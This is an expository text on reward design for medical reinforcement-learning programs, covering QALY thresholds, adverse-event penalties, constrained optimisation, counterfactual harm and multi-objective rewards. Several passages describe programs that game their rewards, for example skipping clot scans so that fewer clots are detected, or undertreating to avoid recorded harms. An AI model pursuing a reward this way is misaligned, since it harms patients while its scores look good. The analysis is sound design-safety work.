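England openly uses QALYs to appraise medicines. NICE's increased threshold of £25,000 to £35,000 per QALY now applies to both new and ongoing appraisals, and NICE expects it to allow three to five more medicines a year, in addition to the roughly 70 it already recommends. *NICE cost-effectiveness thresholds increased as UK strikes trade deal with United States*, in The Pharmaceutical Journal, reported that this was the first change to the standard threshold since NICE began work in 1999, and that it came with a trade deal. A program whose reward includes the price of a QALY, like the diabetes model by Oh and colleagues,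 would have to change some of its prescriptions after such a deal, even though its patients had not changed.

NICE does not value everyone's QALYs equally. A severity weight of 1.7 effectively raises its standard range to £42,500 to £59,500 per QALY. For ultra-rare diseases, NICE uses £100,000 to £300,000, which is four to nine times the unweighted standard range. It can also accept higher prices for some cures and for treatments of diseases that involve serious health inequalities.

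Independent committees apply these rules with some discretion. DIA Global Forum's *NICE Methods Changes* (2026) explains that, under the old range, a committee assessing a medicine between the lower and upper limits would also consider how uncertain the evidence was and how innovative the drug was. A committee can hear from patients, notice that a questionnaire missed what matters to them, and explain why it departed from the usual answer.

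### From evidence to reward

A program that maximises QALYs has no such discretion. If the reward leaves out a patient's wish to know a diagnosis, the program will withhold the diagnosis whenever doing so yields even a slight gain in QALYs. The objection that health is not everything is therefore much stronger against a reward than against a figure that a committee considers. The objection to averages is also stronger, because the program chooses for one person instead of a population.

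The dispute over whose weights to use also changes when no public budget is at stake, because the public then has a weaker claim to set them. A program could use each patient's own weights, which a national committee cannot do. That would be an improvement, provided someone could measure them.

A committee and a program that both followed QALYs would save the same one of Harris's two patients. The disability objection doesn't apply if a program only chooses between ways of extending one patient's life, with quality, cost and burden the same for each, because multiplying the years by a quality weight of 0.6 instead of 0.9 still ranks the longest life first.

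Even when treatment is not scarce, maximising QALYs can disadvantage disabled patients if the reward includes a fixed cost or burden. Suppose a preventive drug adds an average of 0.1 years of life, and the program subtracts 0.002 QALYs a year for taking a daily pill, as in Chen and Marrero's model. Over 35 years, the pills subtract 0.07 QALYs. For a patient with a quality-of-life weight of 0.9, the drug adds 0.09 QALYs, so the program prescribes it. For a disabled patient with a weight of 0.6, it adds only 0.06, so the program does not. The disabled patient goes without the drug, although it would add the same 0.1 years to their life and there is enough for both patients.

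An American hospital that used such a program could well be breaking the 2024 rule. HHS says the law already covers discrimination through algorithms and artificial intelligence, and cites Covid-19 emergency plans, some of which used algorithms that excluded patients with certain disabilities. But it also says it needs more information before it can detail how the law applies to such tools. A doctor with the power to overrule the program could correct its decision, but would first have to notice that it was wrong. The doctor would see only advice not to prescribe a drug with a small benefit, which is often good advice.

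## Adverse events: penalties, constraints and the meaning of harm

A reward based on QALYs falls by the same amount whether a patient loses a year of life to a disease or to a surgeon's mistake. Doctors have long treated these losses differently, and under the maxim "first, do no harm" they are expected to take special care to avoid causing harm themselves. Some designers therefore add a separate penalty for harm from medical care, or limit how much of it a policy may cause. Both approaches require them to decide which events count as harm from care.

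### What counts as an adverse event

An adverse event is harm caused by medical care rather than by the illness. *Differences in the Incidence of Adverse Events in Acute Care Hospitals* quotes the World Health Organization's definition, which covers all aspects of care, including failure to diagnose or treat. Bates and colleagues (2023) used a more specific definition in *The Safety of Inpatient Health Care*, a study of Massachusetts hospitals. According to NEJM Journal Watch, they counted unintended physical injuries from care that led to extra monitoring, extra treatment, a hospital stay or death. An adverse event is preventable if reasonable care would have avoided it. A side effect is an unwanted effect of a treatment and can occur even when doctors use the treatment correctly. It is an adverse event only if it injures the patient.

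Dofetilide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, shows how hard these distinctions are to make. It delays the heart's electrical recovery after each beat, and too long a delay can cause a fatal rhythm, so American regulators require three days of monitoring when a patient starts the drug. Doctors expect a longer delay on the heart tracing as a side effect and respond by lowering the dose. A fatal rhythm is an adverse event, but probably not a preventable one if the doctors chose the dose properly and monitored the patient.

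Levy, Biswas and colleagues (2019), in *Applications of machine learning in decision analysis for dose management for dofetilide*, trained a program on the records of 354 patients starting the drug. Its reward was −10 for the last dose before doctors stopped the drug and 0 for every other dose. Stopping is only a stand-in for the harm that doctors fear. The program receives the same penalty whether a doctor stops the drug in good time or after the patient nearly dies, and no penalty if a patient goes home on the drug and dies a week later.

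Harm from withholding treatment is easier to overlook than harm from treatment. If a doctor misses an infection and the patient dies of it, the death counts as an adverse event under the World Health Organization's definition, even though the infection caused it. Reviewers looking for injuries from drugs and operations may not notice it, and *Adverse diagnostic events in hospitalised patients* (2025) reports that the usual surveillance methods underestimate harmful diagnostic errors. Harm from treatment is more likely to be recorded, so a program penalized for each recorded adverse event could learn to treat too little.

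Bates and colleagues counted falls among the adverse events of nursing care. Suppose a nurse encourages a patient to walk the day after an operation, and the patient falls and breaks a wrist. Keeping the patient in bed would have prevented the fall, but bed rest weakens muscles and makes blood clots and pressure ulcers more likely. Encouraging the patient to walk may have been the right decision despite the fall. If the reward penalised only falls, the best policy would be to keep everyone in bed.

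### How often care causes harm

In the Massachusetts study, nine nurses searched the records of 2,809 admissions from 2018 for possible adverse events, and eight physicians reviewed what they found. At least one adverse event occurred in 23.6% of admissions. The physicians judged 222 of the 978 events (22.7%) preventable and 316 serious or worse. Preventable events that were serious or worse occurred in 1.0% of admissions. Drugs accounted for 39.0% of all events, and surgery and other procedures for 30.4%.

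The Hospitalist reported only fair agreement between the reviewers about adverse events. To decide whether an event was preventable, a reviewer must also judge what better care would have achieved. Studies elsewhere have produced very different results. *The incidence and nature of in-hospital adverse events* (De Vries, Ramrattan and colleagues, 2008) combined eight earlier studies. *Prevalence of Adverse Events in Mexico* covers 3,354 discharges from three hospitals, and *Occurrence and preventability of adverse events in hospitals* (de Lima, Zanetti and colleagues, 2023) reviewed the records of 370 patients in Brazil.

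| Study | Patients or admissions with an adverse event | Judged preventable |
|---|---|---|
| Bates and colleagues | 23.6% | 22.7% |
| de Vries and colleagues (medians) | 9.2% | 43.5% |
| *Prevalence of Adverse Events in Mexico* | 36.6% | 72.8% |
| de Lima and colleagues | 15.7% | 99% |

The reviewers probably used different standards for what better care could have avoided. Differences between hospitals alone seem unlikely to explain why they judged almost every event avoidable in Brazil but fewer than a quarter in Massachusetts. Definitions also affect the totals. A well-known 1991 study found adverse events in only 3.7% of admissions, which Fierce Healthcare attributes to the study's narrower criteria.

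A reward function has to penalise any harm that depends on the choice of treatment. Penalising only preventable events may seem fairer, but it can miss some of this harm. Suppose two antibiotics work equally well, but one damages the kidneys of 2% of patients and the other damages the kidneys of 1%. A reviewer who sees kidney damage after a correct prescription may well call it unpreventable. The program should still choose the safer drug, and it will learn to do so only if the penalty applies to these cases too.

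### Whoever looks harder finds more

American hospitals report how many of their surgical patients develop blood clots in the veins. Bilimoria, Chung and colleagues (2013), in *Evaluation of surveillance bias*, compared these rates with how often each hospital scanned for clots, using 954,926 discharges from 2,786 hospitals. Per 1,000 patients, the quarter of hospitals that scanned least did 32 scans and found 5.0 clots, while the quarter that scanned most did 167 and found 13.5. Hospitals with more accreditations and other signs of quality gave preventive treatment slightly more often (95.5% against 93.3%) but had higher clot rates (6.4 against 4.8 per 1,000).

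The hospitals that scanned least found roughly one clot for every six scans, while those that scanned most found one for every twelve. Hospitals whose patients have more clots would also have reason to scan more, but the lower yield suggests that the second group was scanning many patients whom other hospitals would not have scanned.

Studies of severe brain injury show the same pattern. *Timing of pharmacological thromboprophylaxis in severe traumatic brain injury* reports clots in 5.5% of patients when doctors scanned only on suspicion, 15.1% with one routine scan and 20.7% with two scans a week. The last two figures each come from a single group of patients. Routine scanning found more clots in the veins without reducing the number that reached the lungs, so some of the extra clots may have been harmless.

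If a program with a penalty for detected clots also decided who gets a scan, it could improve its score by ordering fewer scans. Riachi and colleagues made this point with their hypothetical program that skips blood tests. The incentive can arise even when the reward also penalizes deaths. Suppose a patient has a 10% chance of a clot, which kills 1% of patients if doctors find and treat it and 4% if they do not. The reward is −100 for a death and −10 for a detected clot. Ordering the scan has an expected return of 0.1 × (−10 − 1) = −1.1, and skipping it has an expected return of 0.1 × (−4) = −0.4. The program will skip the scan, although this makes death from a clot four times as likely. It would order the scan only if the penalty for a detected clot were below 3.

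The designer can remove this incentive by fixing the schedule of scans in advance, or by penalising only events that become known without a scan, such as deaths. But scanning everybody is expensive, and deaths from clots are rare. Penalising clots can also encourage unnecessary treatment. MDedge's *VTE rate does not accurately measure quality of care* quotes the journal editor Edwin Livingston's warning that many patients may already receive preventive treatment that is unlikely to help them.

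### Putting a price on harm, or a limit

The simplest way to discourage an adverse event is to subtract a penalty from the reward when it happens. If the penalty is 100 and a treatment causes the event in one patient in 1,000, the expected penalty is 100 × 0.001 = 0.1 per patient. The program will choose the treatment if the expected gain per patient is above 0.1. Over 1,000 patients, gains of 0.11 each add up to 110, which is more than the penalty of 100 for the one patient who is harmed.

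Medicine often accepts trades like this, for example when a healthy person has an anaesthetic for a minor operation. But judging the trade well depends on estimating the risk accurately. If 500 past patients received a treatment and none had the event, a program may estimate the risk at zero. Yet if the true risk were 0.6%, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing no events in 500 patients. The program would then have left out an expected penalty of 0.6.

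A constrained Markov decision process sets a limit on harm instead of a price. The program receives a reward r and records a separate cost c for harm at each step, and the designer chooses the largest acceptable expected cost, d:

maximise E[Σₜ γᵗ rₜ] subject to E[Σₜ γᵗ cₜ] ≤ d

The usual way to solve this is to combine both parts in one expression, the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = E[Σₜ γᵗ rₜ] − λ (E[Σₜ γᵗ cₜ] − d), with λ ≥ 0

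Here π is the policy and λ (lambda) is the penalty per unit of harm. Training searches for the policy that maximizes L, raising λ while the expected harm is above the limit and lowering it while the harm is below. Once λ settles, it works like an ordinary penalty. This method lets the designer specify how much harm is acceptable, which is often easier than specifying how bad each event is, and training then finds λ.

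Because the limit applies to an average, it can lead to odd policies. Suppose all patients are alike, and a drug would help each of them equally but injures 2% of those who take it. If the limit is 1%, the best policy gives the drug to half the patients, chosen at random.

A policy can also concentrate harm on a few people. A 1% limit on injuries allows ten among 1,000 patients. A policy that exposes everyone to a 1% risk meets the limit, and so does one that exposes 50 frail patients to a 20% risk and the rest to none. Zhao warns that limits on expected cost may not be enough when a rare violation is severe. Separate limits for each group would help, but the designer would have to know which groups to protect, and rare harms are hard to estimate in small groups.

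To prevent the most serious errors, a designer can remove an action from the program's choices. For example, the designer can block the program from prescribing penicillin to a patient with a recorded severe allergy. Zhao recommends this for strict clinical exclusions, because other rewards can outweigh even a very large penalty.

Even with prohibitions, the program may still choose any dangerous action that the designer forgot to list. Habli, Lawton and Porter (2020) argue in *Artificial intelligence in health care* that nobody can fully specify in advance what a sepsis system should do. For example, the AI Clinician does not take earlier doses into account, so it could recommend a sudden change in a vasopressor dose. A designer who notices this can forbid sudden changes. But hospitals cannot electronically record all the fluid a patient loses, so the program might recommend more fluid for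 a patient who a doctor can see already has too much. A rule based on the recorded measurements cannot reliably prevent that.

### Safety limits on sepsis doses

In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) tried to make the AI Clinician safer. They worked with clinical experts to define four unsafe choices, which were giving too much or too little of each drug, and counted how often doctors had made them.

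| Patient's condition | Unsafe choice | How often doctors made it |
|---|---|---|
| Low blood pressure | No vasopressor and little or no fluid | 53.7% |
| High blood pressure | Highest dose of vasopressor | 2.5% |
| Low blood pressure and signs of too little fluid | No fluid | 53.8% |
| Normal blood pressure and signs of too much fluid | Highest dose of fluid | 37.4% |

Festor and colleagues call these limits constraints, but they built them into the reward as penalties. The program lost 30 points for each unsafe choice, a figure they reached by trial and error. On the AI Clinician's original scale of 100 for survival and −100 for death, an unsafe choice would still score higher than a safe one if it raised the chance of survival by more than 15 percentage points.

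Doctors made at least one of the unsafe choices at 21,489 of the 984,269 decision points. The original AI Clinician would have made them at 20,079 and the retrained version at 18,929. The retrained version made 12% fewer unsafe choices than the doctors but only about 6% fewer than the original. If these choices are as obviously dangerous as Festor and colleagues say, it is strange to leave nearly 19,000 of them in place when a prohibition would have removed them all.

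Some of the doctors' choices may have been right, which is one reason for caution. Doctors most often left low blood pressure untreated in patients who were otherwise fairly well, and they may have decided to tolerate it. They sometimes raise blood pressure deliberately after a brain haemorrhage. Some dying patients probably also remained in the data, despite efforts to exclude them. A strict prohibition would have applied to all these cases. A penalty allows exceptions, but the program makes them when its estimates favour the unsafe dose, and those estimates may be unrelated to a doctor's reasons.

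Festor and colleagues conclude that the extra safety did not reduce performance, but their evidence is weak. They estimated the value of the original policy at 99.5, the retrained policy at 90 and the doctors' policy at 0. If the scale still ran from −100 to 100, these figures would mean that almost no patients die under the original policy and half die under the doctors' policy, neither of which is believable. They also did not test whether patients did worse after the unsafe choices, and they list hazards they had not yet covered, such as giving large amounts of fluid to people with heart failure.

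### Do fewer hospital visits mean less harm?

Basu, Muralidharan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning to Prevent Acute Care Events Among Medicaid Populations*, combined several of these methods. They used the records of 3,175 people on Medicaid, the American public insurance for people with low incomes, in Virginia and Washington. At each step, the program chose one of nine options for a care team, such as help with housing, support for a chronic illness, or waiting. It lost reward for emergency visits and hospital admissions, and gained reward when a patient's calculated risk fell. It also received bonuses for avoiding a visit and for choosing help that matched the patient's main problem. Penalties discouraged unsafe choices, and a filter removed inappropriate options.

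In a simulation, 46% of patients had an emergency visit or admission under the program, compared with 58% under usual practice (a difference of 12 percentage points, 95% confidence interval 2.2 to 21.8). No care team had followed the program's recommendations, and Basu and colleagues say a randomised trial would give stronger evidence.

The program's choices were very different from those of the care teams:

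| Type of help | Care teams | Program |
|---|---|---|
| Chronic illness | 36% | 54% |
| Substance use | under 0.1% | 26% |
| Mental health | 34% | 4% |
| Housing | 10% | 3% |
| Food | 9% | 1% |

Basu and colleagues chose their learning method partly because it should keep recommendations close to actual practice, but a quarter of the program's recommendations were for substance-use support, which the teams had almost never tried. The simulation therefore had very few real cases from which to learn what that support achieves. The same weakness led sepsis programs to recommend too little treatment for the sickest patients.

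The fall in mental health support is the most worrying change, because 38% of the patients had depression. Basu and colleagues reviewed 200 cases in which the program and the teams disagreed, and found that the program often detected substance use behind a patient's anxiety or low mood. That may be true of many patients, but the reward would have encouraged dropping the support anyway, because relieving depression adds little to this reward unless it also prevents an emergency visit.

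An emergency visit is also not an adverse event in itself. Most people go to hospital because they are already ill, and for someone with a heart attack the visit prevents harm. Under this reward, a patient who stays at home with chest pain scores higher than one who calls an ambulance. Basu and colleagues describe no term for death, and a patient who dies at home makes no more visits. They acknowledge that counting hospital use may miss quality of life and patient satisfaction. The reward for fewer visits would be the same whether patients were healthier or had stopped seeking help.

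### Harm compared with what would have happened

All the methods so far count bad events after treatment. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) argues that harm depends on a comparison with what would have happened otherwise. In its example, half of all patients with a disease recover untreated and half die. Treatment 1 cures 60% and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. With either treatment, 80 of every 100 patients survive.

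| In every 100 patients | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Would have died, but live | 30 | 40 |
| Would have lived, but die | 0 | 10 |
| Total survivors | 80 | 80 |

A reward for survival gives the two treatments the same value. Richens and colleagues say that doctors would favour treatment 1 because it never kills anyone who would have lived.

They define the harm of an action by comparing it with a default action, such as giving no treatment. For each patient, the harm is the amount by which the outcome under the default would have been better, or zero if it would not have been better. The benefit is the same comparison in the other direction. They prove that the average gain from any action equals its expected benefit minus its expected harm. With survival worth 1 and death worth 0, that is 0.3 − 0 for treatment 1 and 0.4 − 0.1 for treatment 2. To make a program averse to harm,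 they subtract the harm a second time with a weight:

V = U − λh

where U is the ordinary value of the outcome, h is the harm and λ is now the degree of aversion to harm. With λ = 1, treatment 1 scores 0.8 and treatment 2 scores 0.7.

A designer could get the same result here with an extra penalty for deaths after treatment 2. But if a new version of treatment 2 were harmless and treatment 1 became toxic, the penalty would push the program towards the wrong drug. Richens and colleagues prove more generally that, under mild conditions, any reward based only on the situation, the action and the outcome will give its highest score to a needlessly harmful action after some change in the effects of treatment, even if the program is retrained.

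They also applied the idea to aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug, using a model fitted to trial results. A dose of 19.3 mg a day had the greatest average effect on symptoms. A slightly lower dose reduced that effect by 2% and the expected harm by 90%. Harm here means worse symptoms than the patient would have had without the drug. It does not include side effects, so the calculation leaves out much of what a patient would want to know before choosing a dose.

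Withholding an antibiotic from someone with a treatable infection causes no harm by definition if the default is no treatment, but it can be very harmful if the default is standard care. Richens and colleagues suggest standard care as the default for judging negligence and a placebo for judging a drug. A designer has to choose the default before training, and that choice determines whether the program is trained to avoid harm by omission.

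### What a trial can and cannot show

Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, object that nobody can observe the same patient both with and without a treatment. A randomised trial shows how many people survive in each group, but it does not show which of the treated patients would have lived untreated. If p₀ is the share who survive without treatment and p₁ the share who survive with it, all that follows is

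max(0, p₀ − p₁) ≤ harm ≤ min(p₀, 1 − p₁)

For both treatments in the example by Richens and colleagues, p₀ is 0.5 and p₁ is 0.8, so the harm could be anything from 0 to 0.2. A perfect trial of any size would give identical results for the two treatments. Even the 0.1 figure for treatment 2 assumes that it is equally likely to kill patients who would have recovered without it and those who would have died anyway.

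Richens and colleagues accept that the calculation needs a causal model, but point out that a designer without one can still use the upper limit. Here the upper limit is 0.2 for both treatments, so it gives no reason to choose one over the other. Other researchers narrow the range with assumptions, a common one being that patients who do well under one treatment also tend to do well under another. Taken to its extreme, this assumption gives a harm of zero for both treatments, which is wrong for treatment 2, and no trial could reveal the mistake.

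More information about patients is a better answer. Suppose a blood test could identify the 20% whom treatment 2 will kill. A trial would then show survival in that group falling from 50% to zero, which would establish the harm exactly. But an ordinary reward for survival would then also be enough, because the program would learn not to give those patients treatment 2. Doctors may also be able to tell from how patients die whether the drug or the disease killed them, which could distinguish the two treatments even if they cannot be told apart by survival figures.

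Sawant and Stensrud's second objection is that comparisons of harm can run in a circle. They invent three options for latent tuberculosis, an infection that has not yet made the patient ill:

| Option | Results |
|---|---|
| No treatment | 1/6 die, 5/6 still have latent tuberculosis |
| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 develop tuberculosis that resists strong antibiotics, 1/2 recover with side effects |
| Weak antibiotics | 5/6 develop tuberculosis that resists weak antibiotics, 1/6 recover without side effects |

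They rank resistance to strong antibiotics as worse than resistance to weak ones, and both as worse than latent infection. At least half of patients would then do better with strong antibiotics than with no treatment, and at least half would do better with weak antibiotics than with strong ones. Yet at least two-thirds would do better with no treatment than with weak antibiotics. A doctor who always switched to the option that helps at least as many patients as it harms could end up choosing weak antibiotics, which are worse for most patients than no treatment.

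This is a good argument against just counting how many patients do better or worse, because avoiding a death then counts the same as avoiding some nausea. It has much less force against the formula of Richens and colleagues, which accounts for the size of each gain and loss. Under it, a program switches treatments only if the average outcome improves by more than the extra weight on harm, so every switch improves the average and the program can't return to a treatment it has left.

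Sawant and Stensrud prefer to call a treatment harmful only if its average outcome is worse than that of standard care. A trial can establish this, and the resulting ranking of treatments is never circular. The ranking still depends on the value given to each outcome, and Sawant and Stensrud show that different reasonable-looking values can reverse the order of the three options. By their definition, treatments 1 and 2 are equally good. A patient who cares only about surviving might well agree, since both offer an 80% chance. The case for preferring treatment 1 rests on the idea that a doctor has a special responsibility not to kill someone who would have lived, and people who reject that idea have little reason to want a measure of counterfactual harm.

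Researchers sometimes make claims about this kind of harm without saying so. Basu and colleagues simulated each patient's course under both policies, found no patient who did worse under their program, and report that following it made no patient worse off. Even if a real trial confirmed that the share of patients with a hospital visit fell from 58% to 46%, the share who had a visit only because of the program could be anything from zero to 42%.

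## Putting several outcomes into one number

Many of the rewards described so far mix unlike things, such as death and lactate in sepsis, or health and the burden of pills in high blood pressure. Scalarisation means turning several outcomes into one number. The simplest method is a weighted sum, which multiplies each outcome by a weight and adds the results.

de Saporta, Thierry d'Argenlieu and colleagues (2024), in *Medical follow-up optimization*, use a weighted sum to plan care for multiple myeloma, a blood cancer that tends to return after remission. At each visit their program chooses one of two treatments or none, and sets the next visit 15, 30 or 60 days ahead. It tries to minimise a cost, which is a reward with the sign reversed:

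cost = V + κ × (marker − normal level) × days + β × days of needless treatment + M if the patient dies

The marker is a blood test that rises when the cancer returns, and "days" is the time until the next visit. The four weights are V for the burden of a visit, κ for the disease, β for needless treatment and M for death. De Saporta and colleagues say that setting them is "a very difficult task", and mention that some patients would rather be sedated than go through long and painful treatment. No single value of M suits both these patients and those who want to live whatever the treatment involves.

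Weights can also vary from patient to patient. *Finding Optimal Cancer Treatment using Markov Decision Process to Improve Overall Health* (Deb, Dalal and Basak, 2020) reports simulations in which the best treatment often changed with the patient's finances, a proxy for whether they could afford it. Deb and colleagues welcome this variation. It is realistic where patients pay for their own care, but two people with the same tumour would get different advice, and a doctor who saw only the recommendation would not know that money was the reason.

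### What weighted sums miss

Suppose three treatments have the results below, with survivors' function scored from 0 (fully dependent) to 1 (fully independent). The last three columns give the weighted sum of survival and function for different weights on survival, with the remaining weight on function.

| Treatment | Survival | Function | Weight 0.5 | Weight 0.625 | Weight 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
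| A | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.600 | 0.675 | 0.750 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.700 | 0.675 | 0.650 |
| C | 0.74 | 0.53 | 0.635 | 0.661 | 0.688 |

One treatment dominates another if it is at least as good on every outcome and better on at least one. A treatment or policy is Pareto-optimal if no other dominates it, and A, B and C all are. But C scores higher than A only if the weight on survival is below about 0.59, and higher than B only if it is above about 0.66. No weight meets both conditions, so a program that maximises a weighted sum of these scores will never choose C, but a patient who wants the best function available with at least a 70% chance of survival would.

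Instead of using the moderate treatment, a hospital could try to get the same average result by giving A to half its patients and B to the others. Then 75% would survive, but the survivors' average function would be only 0.50, because more of them would have had A.

The designer can sometimes get C selected by changing what the program adds up. Suppose each survivor gets 0.7 for being alive plus their own function score, and each patient who dies gets 0. The average rewards are then 0.90 × 1.00 = 0.900 for A, 0.60 × 1.50 = 0.900 for B and 0.74 × 1.23 = 0.910 for C, so C scores highest, but only narrowly. If function under C were 0.51 instead of 0.53, C would still not be dominated, but no weights would select it under either method of scoring.

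A strict priority ordering avoids weights. It compares treatments on the most important outcome and uses the next one only to break ties. With survival first, A ranks higher. But A would also rank above a treatment with 89.9% survival and a function score of 0.95, a ranking hardly anyone would want. Since two survival estimates are almost never equal, the second outcome would rarely matter.

### A radiotherapy reward with bonuses

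Designers are not limited to sums. ARCliDS, which Niraula, Sun and colleagues (2023) describe in *A clinical decision support system for AI-assisted decision-making*, recommends a daily radiation dose for the last part of a course of radiotherapy. More radiation makes it likelier that the tumour stops growing, but also likelier that healthy tissue is damaged. For each possible dose, one part of the system predicts the probability of tumour control and the probability of a complication. Another part chooses the dose with the highest reward, which starts from

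r = control × (1 − complication risk)

For lung cancer, the program adds 2 if control is above 0.70 and the risk is below 0.172. If a dose misses that target, the program adds 1 as long as control is above 0.50 and the risk is below 0.50.

| Control | Complication risk | Product | Bonus | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.71 | 0.171 | 0.589 | 2 | 2.589 |
| 0.90 | 0.173 | 0.744 | 1 | 1.744 |
| 0.51 | 0.490 | 0.260 | 1 | 1.260 |
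| 0.49 | 0.050 | 0.466 | 0 | 0.466 |

Between the first two rows, avoiding two complications per thousand patients counts for more than controlling another 190 tumours. Between the last two, a gain of two percentage points in tumour control counts for more than a nearly tenfold increase in the risk of a complication. A single patient may never face exactly these choices, but smaller versions will arise whenever a dose falls close to a threshold.

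The predictions are also far too rough for a threshold with three decimal places. Niraula and colleagues had detailed data on 67 lung cancer patients. Their model's ability to tell who would have a complication averaged 0.79, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, with a standard deviation of 0.17 between test runs. A target of 17.2% makes sense for a group of patients, because a hospital can count their complications, but for one patient it turns a negligible difference between two uncertain estimates into a whole point of reward.

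The product is also flawed, because it is zero whenever a complication is certain, whether or not the tumour is controlled, even though many people would accept some lung damage to be rid of a cancer.

Niraula and colleagues report that the system improved on 74% of the bad decisions doctors had made for lung cancer patients. They counted a lower dose as an improvement for every patient who had suffered a complication, including those whose tumour had not been controlled and who might have needed a higher dose. The 74% therefore partly reflects a decision to put avoiding complications ahead of controlling the tumour.

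### Which goals a reward can express

The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed that every goal can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single number received over time, an idea known as the reward hypothesis. Bowling and colleagues showed that, for a reward based only on the latest step, this holds exactly when a person's preferences satisfy the five axioms described earlier. Some ordinary medical goals violate at least one of these axioms.

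A limit on harm can violate the independence axiom. Suppose a hospital wants to cure as many patients as possible, provided that treatment harms no more than 10% of its patients.

| Plan | Cured | Harmed | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug X for everyone | 50% | 8% | yes |
| Drug Y for everyone | 80% | 14% | no |
| X for half, Z for half | 45% | 5% | yes |
| Y for half, Z for half | 60% | 8% | yes |

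The hospital prefers X to Y when everyone gets the same drug. But if half the patients get a mild drug, Z, it prefers Y for the other half. This reversal violates the independence axiom. A defender of the axiom could reasonably ask why the better drug for one patient should depend on what other patients receive. The hospital might answer that it has a limited number of beds for people with complications, which is a good reason for a hospital but a poor one for a doctor with a single patient.

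Strict priorities violate the continuity axiom. If survival always comes first, no improvement in function can make up for even a tiny loss of survival, so no gamble can balance the two.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove more generally that if a goal depends on several rewards, and a single reward using the same states and actions ranks all policies in the same way as that goal, then a weighted sum of the separate rewards does too. Therefore, except in trivial cases, no such single reward is equivalent to strict priorities, maximising the worst of several outcomes, counting how many targets a policy meets, or maximising one outcome subject to a minimum on another.

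This standard is demanding because the reward has to rank every policy correctly, not just put the best one first. Skalse and Abate defend it by pointing out that training seldom finds the best policy, so the ranking of the others matters. If only the best policy mattered, a designer could make any fixed treatment rule optimal by rewarding adherence to it, but would need to know the right rule beforehand. ARCliDS can use a formula that is not a weighted sum because it makes a single decision and calculates its reward from predicted probabilities. A program that makes many decisions and collects rewards as events happen cannot use such a formula so easily.

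Skalse and Abate also prove that risk aversion over the whole return generally has no equivalent reward function. Suppose a patient values a life at the square root of its total QALYs, so each extra QALY adds less value than the one before. The patient must choose between 3 more QALYs for certain and an even chance of 8 more or none. With no QALYs so far, the certain option is worth √3 ≈ 1.73 and the gamble 0.5 × √8 ≈ 1.41. With 16 QALYs so far, the certain option is worth √19 ≈ 4.36 and the gamble 0.5 × √24 + 0.5 × √16 ≈ 4.45. The better choice therefore depends on the QALYs already accumulated, even when the patient's current health and options are the same.

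*Scalar reward is not enough* quotes its opponents as saying that a single reward can represent risk-averse preferences. This is true if the state includes the QALYs lived so far, because the designer can then reward each increase in the square root of the total. But in most of the systems covered here, the state describes only the patient's present health, so a single reward can't represent those preferences.

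Rewards may need to depend on past decisions even when risk plays no part. Bowling and colleagues discuss a puzzle that can be adapted to antibiotics. A patient will have two infections, and to avoid resistance the doctor wants to use a different drug for each, in either order. Let P₁ and Q₁ be the rewards for drugs P and Q in the first infection, and P₂ and Q₂ the rewards in the second. Both plans that switch drugs should score more than both plans that repeat one. No choice of rewards can achieve this, because the plans that switch, P₁ + Q₂ and Q₁ + P₂, have the same combined total as the plans that repeat, P₁ + P₂ and Q₁ + Q₂. As in the chemotherapy example, the designer can solve this by adding the first drug to the state. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) gives efficient algorithms that test whether a task has a suitable reward and construct one if it does, but the designer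 must know how the environment works to use them.

A last group of goals is about keeping options open. A patient may want surgery to remain available in case radiotherapy fails, whether or not they ever need it. Skalse and Abate show that a designer who knows exactly how treatments work can write a reward for such a goal by penalising every state from which surgery is impossible. If the effects of treatment are unknown or change, no single reward is enough.

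| Clinical goal | Can one reward express it? |
|---|---|
| As many survivors as possible | Yes |
| The highest average total of QALYs | Yes |
| Survival plus a fixed bonus for each day off a ventilator | Yes |
| No repeat of the last antibiotic | Yes, if the state includes past drugs |
| QALYs with aversion to risk | Yes, if the state includes past QALYs |
| Keeping surgery possible | Only if the designer knows which states rule it out |
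| Survival first, function only to break ties | No |
| Best function with at least 70% survival | No |
| Best result on the worse of pain and mobility | No |

Programs can still pursue the goals in the last three rows, but only with algorithms built to handle several rewards at once. Skalse and Abate list existing algorithms for strict priorities and for limits.

### Leaving the choice to the patient

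Another approach is to calculate each outcome separately and let the patient and doctor choose the treatment. *Set-valued dynamic treatment regimes for competing outcomes* (Laber, Lizotte and Ferguson, 2012) objects to weighted sums because someone has to decide, for example, that one unit of benefit is worth three units of side effects, and future patients would not all agree.

With their method, clinicians only have to specify how large a difference in each outcome must be before it matters. The method recommends a single treatment if that treatment is meaningfully better on one outcome and not meaningfully worse on the other. Otherwise it recommends both. Clinicians can probably set these thresholds more reliably than weights, because this doesn't require comparing pain with weight gain.

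*Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes for Data-Driven Decision Support* (Lizotte and Laber, 2016) extended the idea to any number of treatments and decisions. The value of a treatment today depends on what the patient chooses later, so the method keeps a treatment if it is undominated under at least one sequence of later choices. This also allows patients to change their minds, for instance after experiencing a side effect. On data from a schizophrenia trial, the method offered more choice than an earlier one based on weights.

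Ignoring small differences causes an unexpected problem. Lizotte and Laber give an example with three treatments, where a difference of less than 0.5 does not matter:

| Treatment | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Second | 3.0 | 5.2 |
| Third | 1.8 | 5.6 |

The first treatment eliminates the second, since it is much better on outcome 1 and only 0.3 worse on outcome 2. The second eliminates the third in the same way. But the first does not eliminate the third, because it is 0.7 worse on outcome 2. A patient choosing between the first and third would therefore have both options, but would lose the third once the second became available. Lizotte and Laber switch to a stricter test for eliminating treatments, which keeps all three here.

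The drawback of this approach is that it produces long lists. If two treatments differ at random on two unrelated outcomes, there is a 50% chance that one dominates the other. With five outcomes the chance is about 6%, so the program would nearly always list both treatments without choosing between them.

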